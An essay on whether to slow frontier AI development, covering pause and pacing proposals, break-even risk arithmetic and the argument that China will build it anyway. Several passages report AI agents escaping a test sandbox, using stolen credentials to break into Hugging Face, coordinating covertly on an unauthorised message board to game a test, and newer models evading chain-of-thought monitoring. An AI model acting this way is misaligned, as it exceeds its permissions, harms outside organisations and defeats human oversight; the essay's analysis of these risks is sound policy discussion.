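# Giving up frontier AI capability to avoid harm, and the problem of competition with China

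## The proposal to slow down and the argument for it in outline

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write software, operate computers and work through research tasks for hours with little supervision. Some of the people who build them, including the chief scientists of several leading companies, think the models may soon improve faster than anyone can make them safe, and that the world should be able to slow AI development somewhat to avoid severe harm. The most common reply is that China will not slow down, so American restraint would give China the lead without removing the danger.

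### Who builds frontier models, and why pace has become urgent

Developers make a frontier model by training a very large neural network on text, images and code, and then training it further on tasks. This takes so many specialised chips that few organisations can afford it. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The Chinese companies release many of their models as open weights, so anyone can download the trained network and run it.

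The pace of frontier AI progress depends partly on chips and partly on research, which means choosing experiments, writing the code for them and interpreting the results. People used to do all of this work. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic article, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

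Favaro and Clark also described a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52 times, where a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four. (The multiple depends on how much slack the starting code contains, so it is no forecast for real training runs.)

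The evidence is thinner on whether models can choose what to work on. Anthropic picked 129 moments because the researcher had gone off course and left room for improvement, then asked its models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

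If AI systems do take over most of this work, each generation could shorten the wait for the next. Researchers call the full version, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, recursive self-improvement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a statement of OpenAI's policy, Lehane (2026) wrote that this had not arrived by September 2026, but that AI agents could already do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. OpenAI is working to automate more of its research, and Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of it by March 2028.

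Finding out why a model misbehaves takes human time, and so does passing a law. The worry is that if capabilities accelerate and this work does not, developers could lose control of their systems, meaning they could no longer correct or stop them. No one knows how sharp the acceleration will be. Favaro and Clark point out that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and that chips or electricity could become one too. Still, anyone who waits for the acceleration before working out how to slow it will have very little time to do so.

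### Five requests that go by the same name

People use "slowing down AI" for at least five different requests.

| Request | What stops | What goes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent ban | Development beyond some level of capability, for good | Use of systems below that level |
| Pause | Development of more capable models, for a fixed time or until the world meets a condition | Use of existing models; safety research |
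| Pacing | Nothing stops, but capabilities improve more slowly | Training and research |
| Withholding a finished model | Public release of that model | The developer's own use of it, and work on the next one |
| Building the means to slow down later | Nothing | Everything, while governments and companies prepare |

Permanent bans have few prominent advocates. The best-known text that sounds like a call for one is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in late 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology. The statement, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on systems that would significantly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely and controllably. Because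 it could be lifted, it is a pause under the definitions above, aimed at one kind of system. A sceptic could fairly object that such demanding conditions might never be met.

Pacing appeals to people who think that a long halt cannot last. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US Treasury official, described a fatalistic belief in the industry that if a technology can exist, someone will eventually invent it. Martin explained in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the hope behind pacing is to slow development enough for safeguards to be ready in time. Pacing is harder to verify than a pause, however. An inspector checking a pause has to determine whether anyone is training a more capable model, while checking pacing requires the parties to agree first on a rate of progress and a way to measure it.

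Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it. DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026) noted that Anthropic has reportedly held back some of its most advanced models for fear of severe cyberattacks. But withholding a model does not necessarily slow AI development. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), observed that a leading laboratory that uses its best model for its own research still pushes the frontier forward and widens its lead. Howard, who opposes slowing down, suggested that anyone serious about it would bar the leader from using its top model for frontier research and give everyone else access.

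Withholding a model from release also does not protect anyone if the model escapes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI said one of the two was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

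The last request in the table is the mildest, and it is the one that drew the widest support from inside the industry.

### From the 2023 letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

The public campaign for a slowdown began in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. A footnote listed technologies on which society had already "hit pause", including human cloning and changes to the human germline. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories within days, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000,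 but the leading laboratories continued training.

Three years later, the companies themselves began making part of the argument. Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Four days later, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, coordinate a slowdown when needed. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, Altman said that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

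On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond human understanding or control. Society may therefore need the option to buy time. But they said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on such tools, including technology, rules and institutions, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

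The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now, though many readers missed this. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, opened with the claim that top staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the request correctly and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and found that "they don't want a pause". Some signatories do go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and Gao's colleague Micah Carroll thought that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

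akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the first day, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, as Willison (2026) recorded. The names near the top included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, along with the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines and senior figures at Google DeepMind.

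OpenAI and Anthropic then both endorsed the statement as companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter as thezvi, reproduced their words in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI hedged more than Anthropic, saying that acceleration may at some future point be so high that the world will need to pace it. Altman also said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

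According to a tally quoted by thezvi, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. So although the statement is good evidence of what many senior researchers fear, it is poor evidence of what the typical employee thinks. It is hardly evidence of opinion inside Chinese laboratories, since four American companies account for 1,116 of the first 1,134 signatures.

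Some critics thought the signatories had asked for too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, welcomed the statement as progress but called "pace" a weasel word. He wanted them to request "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with the sentiment but doubted the tactics, since many people would not have signed a statement that used the word "stop". The compromise statement did not specify what would trigger a slowdown or what form it would take, and the companies might well disagree on these details. By September, after Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, the heads of rival laboratories were calling outright for a slowdown.

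### The argument in four premises

The case for actually slowing down, as opposed to preparing to, has roughly this form:

1. Progress in frontier capability at its present pace risks severe harm.
2. Slowing that progress would reduce the risk.
3. The reduction is worth the benefits that slowing would lose or delay.
4. The conduct of rivals does not cancel the gain.

Therefore developers should slow down.

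Premise 1 requires only that there be a serious risk, so someone who thinks frontier AI will most likely turn out well can accept it. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* presumably include many such people.

Premise 2 is a separate claim, because extra time helps only if people can use it. Altman and Pachocki give a reason to doubt that they can. They expect that safety researchers will need capable AI systems working alongside them to make enough progress, in which case some of the capability has to come first. But researchers' reliance on AI can also be a reason to slow down now. A commentator whom thezvi quoted used to think slowing down was pointless, because an extra year at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have changed nothing. The commentator now thinks that an extra six months might decide the outcome, because AI agents have made the best safety researchers so much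 faster. If that is right, a month of delay would allow more safety research today than in 2019.

Premise 3 is harder to defend for a permanent ban than for pacing. Advanced AI could speed up the development of new medicines. Pacing delays such benefits, and people who would have benefited will die while they wait. A permanent ban on the systems that would provide these benefits would give them up entirely, so its defenders must show a much larger reduction in risk.

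The first three premises concern how fast the world develops AI. Premise 4 links that pace to what a particular developer or country ought to do, and the China reply is an objection to this premise. The weaker form of the reply is that Chinese developers would reach the same capabilities anyway, so the world would run the same risk a little later. The stronger form is that slowing down would make matters worse, because the front-runner would then be less careful or would serve an authoritarian state. Favaro and Clark take the stronger form seriously, writing that a slowdown that merely let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

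Neither form gives reason to think that frontier AI is safe, that extra time would be useless, or that the benefits cannot wait. Critics of a slowdown often believe one or more of these things, but they need other arguments for them. The stronger form even relies on something close to premise 1, because who led would matter much less if the technology could do no great harm.

The reply is also aimed at unilateral restraint, in which one company or country slows down whatever its rivals do. Under mutual restraint, rivals slow down together, each on condition that the others do, and the objection becomes whether they would agree and keep their word. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported in December that Amodei supports a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. Favaro and Clark had taken much the same position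 in June, saying that an effective slowdown would probably be a good thing and that Anthropic would expect to join one if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

People who hold this view accept the first three premises, at least provisionally, and think the fourth is false for now. They therefore have a reason to try to make it true, and *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government for roughly that kind of help. Someone who rejects premise 1 would see little point in building tools for a slowdown, even if China were ready to agree to one.

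## When avoiding harm justifies giving up capability

Slowing down makes sense if the harm it prevents outweighs the loss from delaying AI's benefits. Comparing the two requires some idea of how likely a catastrophe is and how far extra time would lower that likelihood, and nobody can measure either well. The available evidence consists of a few incidents, the judgement of those who build the models, and a handful of outside reviews.

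### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented incident is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026, which was larger than early accounts suggested. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported the findings of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Roughly 700 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

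OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these agents were supposed to work separately. Once they could leave each other messages, they divided the work and began to describe themselves as a swarm. No human told them to attack anything. They were trying to pass a very hard test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. Many agents had found the correct answer days earlier but kept attacking another company because they believed the grading software would require more. It did not, so continuing the attack did not raise their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

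On a fairly reassuring reading of this, the remedy is to switch on safeguards that OpenAI already had, which does not require anyone to slow down. OpenAI ran the test without the protections that surround its public products. Its staff later measured the effect of ChatGPT's usual set-up and found that it could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Monitoring software that OpenAI already used elsewhere would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

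But a company with every reason to be careful had not switched them on. One of its teams had noticed agents using the message board in late May, and the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand what it meant. Slowing down gives a developer time to do what it already knows how to do. OpenAI seems to have drawn that conclusion, since it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

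OpenAI and Anthropic have both had this problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as bad as these, so such behaviour is rare, at least among cases that this kind of search can find.

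### Who fears a catastrophe, and how likely they think it is

No one was hurt at Hugging Face, and the economic damage was small. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm with the same flaws and greater capabilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The possible damage would then keep growing with capability.

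This assumes that the flaws persist as the models improve. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gave some reasons to think they might. Developers reward a model for behaving well in the situations they have thought of, and then hope that the good behaviour carries over to others. There is no satisfactory theory of when it does, so OpenAI relies heavily on checking, mainly by monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI tries not to train this reasoning directly, so that the model has no incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reported that this check is becoming less reliable, because newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. Pachocki concluded that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

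Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade is greater than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Hubinger was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic over what Coxon saw as a reckless race with OpenAI.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this figure, because there are no data to derive it from and people who expect AI to be dangerous are probably more likely to go into alignment research. Critics also doubt the companies' sincerity. Axios quoted the New York legislator Alex Bores, who pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits while its leaders warned of AI's dangers. That is a good reason to distrust OpenAI's lobbying, but a weaker reason to doubt Hubinger, who said publicly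 that Hubinger's employer has no plan for making superintelligence safe, or Coxon, who gave up a job.

Outside reviewers are calmer about present models, though not for very comforting reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". (This was a fairly light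 review, based on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. It made no redactions.)

If the risk is low because capability is limited, each improvement in capability removes some of the protection. A second, better-informed review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared in November. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

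Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject this picture in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), although they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI has effects more than capability will. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They do not assume that automating AI research ends in superintelligence, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

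Their point about slow adoption is strong against any scenario in which harm comes through the ordinary economy. It is weaker against something like the Hugging Face break-in, where agents acted from inside a laboratory and no outside organisation had to adopt anything first. Pachocki agrees with them that current methods improve easily measured skills faster than open-ended ones. A model can therefore get steadily better at breaking into computers, where success is easy to check, without getting better at having good values, which are harder to check.

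### The break-even rule

Even people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can work out how high it would have to be to justify a delay. Let Δp be the fall in that probability which a delay of T years would bring about. Let V be what a catastrophe would destroy, and c what each year of delay costs. The delay is worth it if

Δp × V > c × T

so the smallest fall that justifies it is c × T / V.

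Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose also that advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, so each year of delay results in 30 million more deaths. A one-year delay would then break even in lives if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by 30 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points.

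Both population figures are about right. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the world's population at about 8.2 billion in 2024 and 8.3 billion in 2026. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year. Using 62 million deaths and 8.3 billion people still gives 0.37.

If Hubinger is right and the risk is 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes about one twenty-seventh of the danger. If the risk is 1%, the delay has to remove more than a third of it, which is a lot to achieve in one year. If the risk is only 0.3%, a year's delay would not be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe. So someone who doubts premise 1 can reject a slowdown on this arithmetic without being callous, while someone with Hubinger's beliefs can hardly avoid favouring one if the extra time would be of some use.

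T is how long the benefits are delayed, which may be less time than the policy lasts. For example, halving the rate of progress for two years delays them by one year. No one loses the models that already exist.

The assumption that AI would prevent half of all deaths is generous and favours speed. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths, the break-even figure would be 0.07 points. Cures developed by even a very capable AI system would still depend on clinical trials, factories and hospitals. If those are the bottleneck, reaching some level of capability a year later delays the cures by less than a year. Kapoor and colleagues' view that organisations change slowly therefore implies less harm from delay as well as less danger from AI.

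But V is smaller for lesser disasters. If the catastrophe would kill one person in ten, the threshold rises to 3.7 points. Even at only $100,000 a life, 30 million deaths amount to $3 trillion, several times the damage Amodei describes from a botnet. Under these assumptions, the botnet alone would not come close to justifying a year's delay, so the case for one depends on the chance of something much worse.

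### Life-years and future generations

One objection is that some deaths take away more years of life than others, and most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each person it saved only ten more years, while a catastrophe took an average of 40 years from everyone, counting life-years would lower the threshold from 0.37 to about 0.09 points, making delay easier to justify.

The result is very different if AI can stop people from ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people now alive and supposes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Without it, they have about 40 years left. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which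 is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

Delay is also an option, so Bostrom calculates how long it would be best to wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of about eight months. The break-even rule above, counting lives and assuming that AI prevents half of deaths, would justify a delay of about 17 years from the same starting point.

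Part of this difference comes from assuming that AI would prevent nearly all deaths instead of half, but a surprising amount comes from a simplification in the model. To give people an average of 40 years left, Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5%, a year. That means about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The actual rate is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are not close to death.

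The effect on the answer is large. In Bostrom's model, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and k is the rate at which safety research shrinks the risk (here about 0.105). With m₀ at 2.5%, the model favours launching at a risk of 18.6%, which takes eight months to reach. With m₀ at 0.75%, it favours waiting until the risk is about 6%, which takes about 11 years. (Somewhat less in reality, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.) Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. I think the eight months should carry very little weight in arguments about slowing down.

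If people care less about years in the distant future, the best delay usually gets longer, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Giving priority to the worst-off shortens the best delay, because old and sick people have the least time to wait.

These calculations leave out people who do not exist yet. About 130 million people are born each year, so including everyone born over the next century raises the number of lives at stake from 8.2 billion to about 21 billion and lowers the threshold to roughly 0.14 percentage points. Someone who cares equally about every future generation would accept a much longer delay. If humanity could last a billion years, a one-year delay loses about a billionth of its future, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom himself made this argument in 2003. The 2026 paper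 leaves that perspective for future work without retracting the argument.

| What counts | Fall in risk that justifies one year's delay (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Lives now; AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.07 |
| Life-years now; AI prevents half of deaths and adds ten years to each life it saves | 0.09 |
| Lives now and for the next century; AI prevents half of present deaths | 0.14 |
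| Lives now; AI prevents half of deaths | 0.37 |
| Life-years now; AI stops ageing; actual death rate | about 0.7 |
| Life-years now; AI stops ageing; Bostrom's death rate | about 2.4 |
| All generations over a billion years | 0.0000001 |

(The two rows in which AI stops ageing are for a risk that is already low. The threshold is a little lower when the risk is high.)

But counting future generations does not justify waiting forever. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, could end civilisation, and safe superintelligence might protect against them. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of launching AGI. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, another year of waiting helps only if it cuts the launch risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be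 a rational gamble for humanity.

The mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. It is odd to decide the fate of a species by looking only at the members now alive, but it would also be odd to ignore their deaths because the numbers in the table's last row are so small. I think the first four rows are the most useful for policy, since they don't depend on a cure for ageing or a billion-year future.

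### Irreversibility and consent

A gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years has the same expected value in life-years as a plan to kill 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the plan, and many people who reject it think that something other than expected life-years must matter.

One possible justification for giving up capability is that some harms are irreversible. If a developer waits a year over a danger that turns out to be imaginary, it can resume development and the benefits arrive late. But if it goes ahead and the danger is real, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake. When no one can give a trustworthy probability of the danger, this seems a good reason to risk waiting unnecessarily, since people can correct that mistake.

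The risk of irreversible harm is not a decisive reason to delay, because delay also causes irreversible harm, such as the deaths of people waiting for a cure. Bostrom also worries that a temporary moratorium could become permanent, or that enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarianism. These worries are more serious for a worldwide prohibition than for a company that spends an extra six months testing a model.

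A related argument is that expected value favours waiting, because a developer who waits can learn from testing the system before deciding whether to launch it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models regular safety tests that a dangerous system tends to fail. In one scenario, testing doubled the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and reduced the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortened the wait by two years because good results allowed an earlier launch. The tests help only if the developer is willing to stop the launch after a bad result.

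Consent is a separate consideration. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios, and that complaint would stand even if the gamble had good odds. In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient normally decides whether to have the operation. With AI, a few companies are deciding for 8.2 billion people, most of whom have never heard of those companies. People's interests also conflict, since a dying 80-year-old might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse.

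One objection is that nobody consented to a slowdown either, and some people will die of diseases that faster progress would have cured. Societies also allow drivers, airlines and chemical plants to impose small risks on others without asking each person. But the law limits those risks, and no one would license an airline with a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody on Earth. Most people also see a moral difference between killing someone and being slow to invent a cure.

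I find the consent argument persuasive. It supports asking people, through laws and elections, before imposing a large risk on them, but it doesn't establish how long to wait. A country's voters could accept that risk only for themselves.

### What the extra time would buy

None of these arguments justifies a delay if the time would be wasted. Amodei thinks it would have been wasted in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in interesting ways that researchers can study. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something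 going seriously wrong.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is some evidence for this. Within about five weeks of discovering the break-in, its researchers had identified four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to it, built a test for one of the worst, and begun designing training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is impossible. They could not have done that work on a 2023 model, because no 2023 model would have behaved that way. However, they were mostly correcting failures they had already seen. The larger problem is making good behaviour carry over to situations no one has anticipated, and it is much less clear that another year would solve that.

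One objection to giving up capability is that safety research needs frontier models. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists a version of this among common reasons for not slowing down: if safety work goes best just before someone builds the dangerous system, developers should get as close to it as possible and only then stop. Pachocki gives examples of safety progress that came from capability progress. For example, developers could not monitor a model's written reasoning until models reasoned in writing.

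Bostrom builds this objection into the model by assuming that safety research makes moderate progress before the critical system exists, very rapid progress for the first few months after, and slower progress from then on. Under those assumptions, it is often best to hurry at first and then pause for between a few months and a little over a year.

This is a good argument against having paused in 2019, and perhaps in 2023. But it concerns when to slow down, so those who accept it need to say how they will know when that time has come. Pachocki expects the present speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, and the METR reviewers think that Anthropic's July models may have crossed an early-warning threshold for it. Anyone who waits for more definite signs could easily slow down too late. A developer that slows down without stopping can also keep training somewhat better models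 and using them for safety research, so the objection applies mainly to a full pause.

Another problem with the objection is that more capable models give safety researchers new tools but can also break old ones, as is now happening to chain-of-thought monitoring. If that continues, a researcher might learn more in a year from a model whose reasoning is still readable than from a better model whose reasoning is not.

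### What happens when a pause ends

A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capability once it ends. Suppose governments forbid the training of more capable models for two years, while factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms. If the available computing power doubles every year, developers will have four times as much when the pause ends as when it began. They could use all of it at once and make two years' progress in a few months. This unused computing power is called a compute overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that the world would have had no chance to learn from living with the intermediate models. In an extreme case, chips would improve so much during the pause that people could run dangerous models on consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

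The objection is right that a sudden jump would be dangerous, since the argument for slowing down is largely that people need time to adapt. But the jump would at most bring AI back to where it would have been without the pause, and the world would have had two more years for safety research before it happened. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much of that research applies to the more capable models that come after the jump.

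The overhang would also probably be smaller than the simple calculation suggests. Companies buy chips because they expect to use them, so a credible two-year ban on frontier training would reduce orders, though many chips would still go to running existing models. A government that can stop large training runs could presumably also limit their growth afterwards, for example by capping how much developers can increase the computing power in a run every six months. Pacing growth in this way avoids most of the difficulty, because it prevents a large gap between the models that exist and the models that developers could build.

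So the overhang is a serious objection to a long pause that ends all at once, but a weak one to a year of pacing. The objection also assumes that progress would be smooth if nobody intervened, when automated AI research could cause a sudden jump even without a pause.

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defence. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and it may take powerful, well-aligned AI to secure critical infrastructure or stop rogue agents in real time. Pachocki does not think this excuses recklessness, and describes the present as a narrow window for using the best available models to tighten security. Defenders can do much of that work during a slowdown, because it relies on models that already exist. But they would need better models if someone else went on to build a more dangerous attacker.

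## The claim that rivals will build it anyway

On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the usual reason for not slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

Bessent's remark makes three claims. The first two are the two forms of the China reply, that restraint would change nothing and that it would make things worse. The third is that competition leaves developers no choice, as "we can't" suggests, so nobody can blame them for carrying on. These claims need different evidence and sometimes conflict. For example, if it matters enormously who develops the technology first, a front-runner's decision to stop would change something.

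### Would restraint change nothing?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop training models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. This is the replaceability argument, the claim that an act does no harm, or is excusable, because someone else would otherwise do it. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

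1. A rival is able and willing to build the same system.
2. The rival would build it at the same time, or so soon afterwards that the difference does not matter.
3. Our stopping would not change how the rival behaves.
4. If the outcome is the same either way, we have no reason to stop.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the last premise in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Glover describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but points out that someone else will take the job otherwise. Glover thought that anyone who judges acts by their outcomes has to take this argument seriously. If someone else would do the same work, refusing the job saves no one. But the argument also requires the side effects to be the same, and a refusal may influence other scientists.

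Glover distinguished this argument from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has harmed someone. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, however small. A company that argues that its own work brings dangerous AI forward by only a week or two is reasoning like a bandit who takes one bean from each bowl.

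Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), went further and rejected premise 4 even where replacement is complete. Suppose two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough to kill. Neither shooter made a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Similarly, if four AI companies would replace a fifth that stopped, the five together still bring about the result. This gives the five a strong reason to stop together, but a much weaker reason for any one of them to stop while the others carry on.

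The first premise is often false for technologies in general. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing huge numbers of people. Frontier AI is very different, because several rich companies are already trying to build the same thing. The premise is less certain for individual researchers. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, once made replaceability one of its main ideas. Todd (2015), in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, gave it less emphasis, because when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often finds no suitable substitute and leaves it unfilled.

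On premise 3, Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that a pause by a single laboratory would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation needed. Williams and Freund were more hopeful in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. They thought a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have pushed others to act. No leading company has tried a long pause, so there is little evidence either way.

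### A withdrawal that buys three months

Premise 2, that rivals will build it anyway, is the weakest, because rivals usually replace only part of the capability that was given up, or replace it late. Grace describes a habit of treating any finite delay as no delay, so that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time".

Suppose company A would reach some dangerous level of capability in 12 months, and its nearest rival, B, in 18. If A withdraws and B carries on as before, the world reaches that level six months later. But A's researchers will look for other jobs, its customers will go elsewhere, and someone will buy its chips. If this lets B work 20% faster, B needs 15 months instead of 18, and A's withdrawal delays the outcome by three months. B would have to work 50% faster to eliminate the delay.

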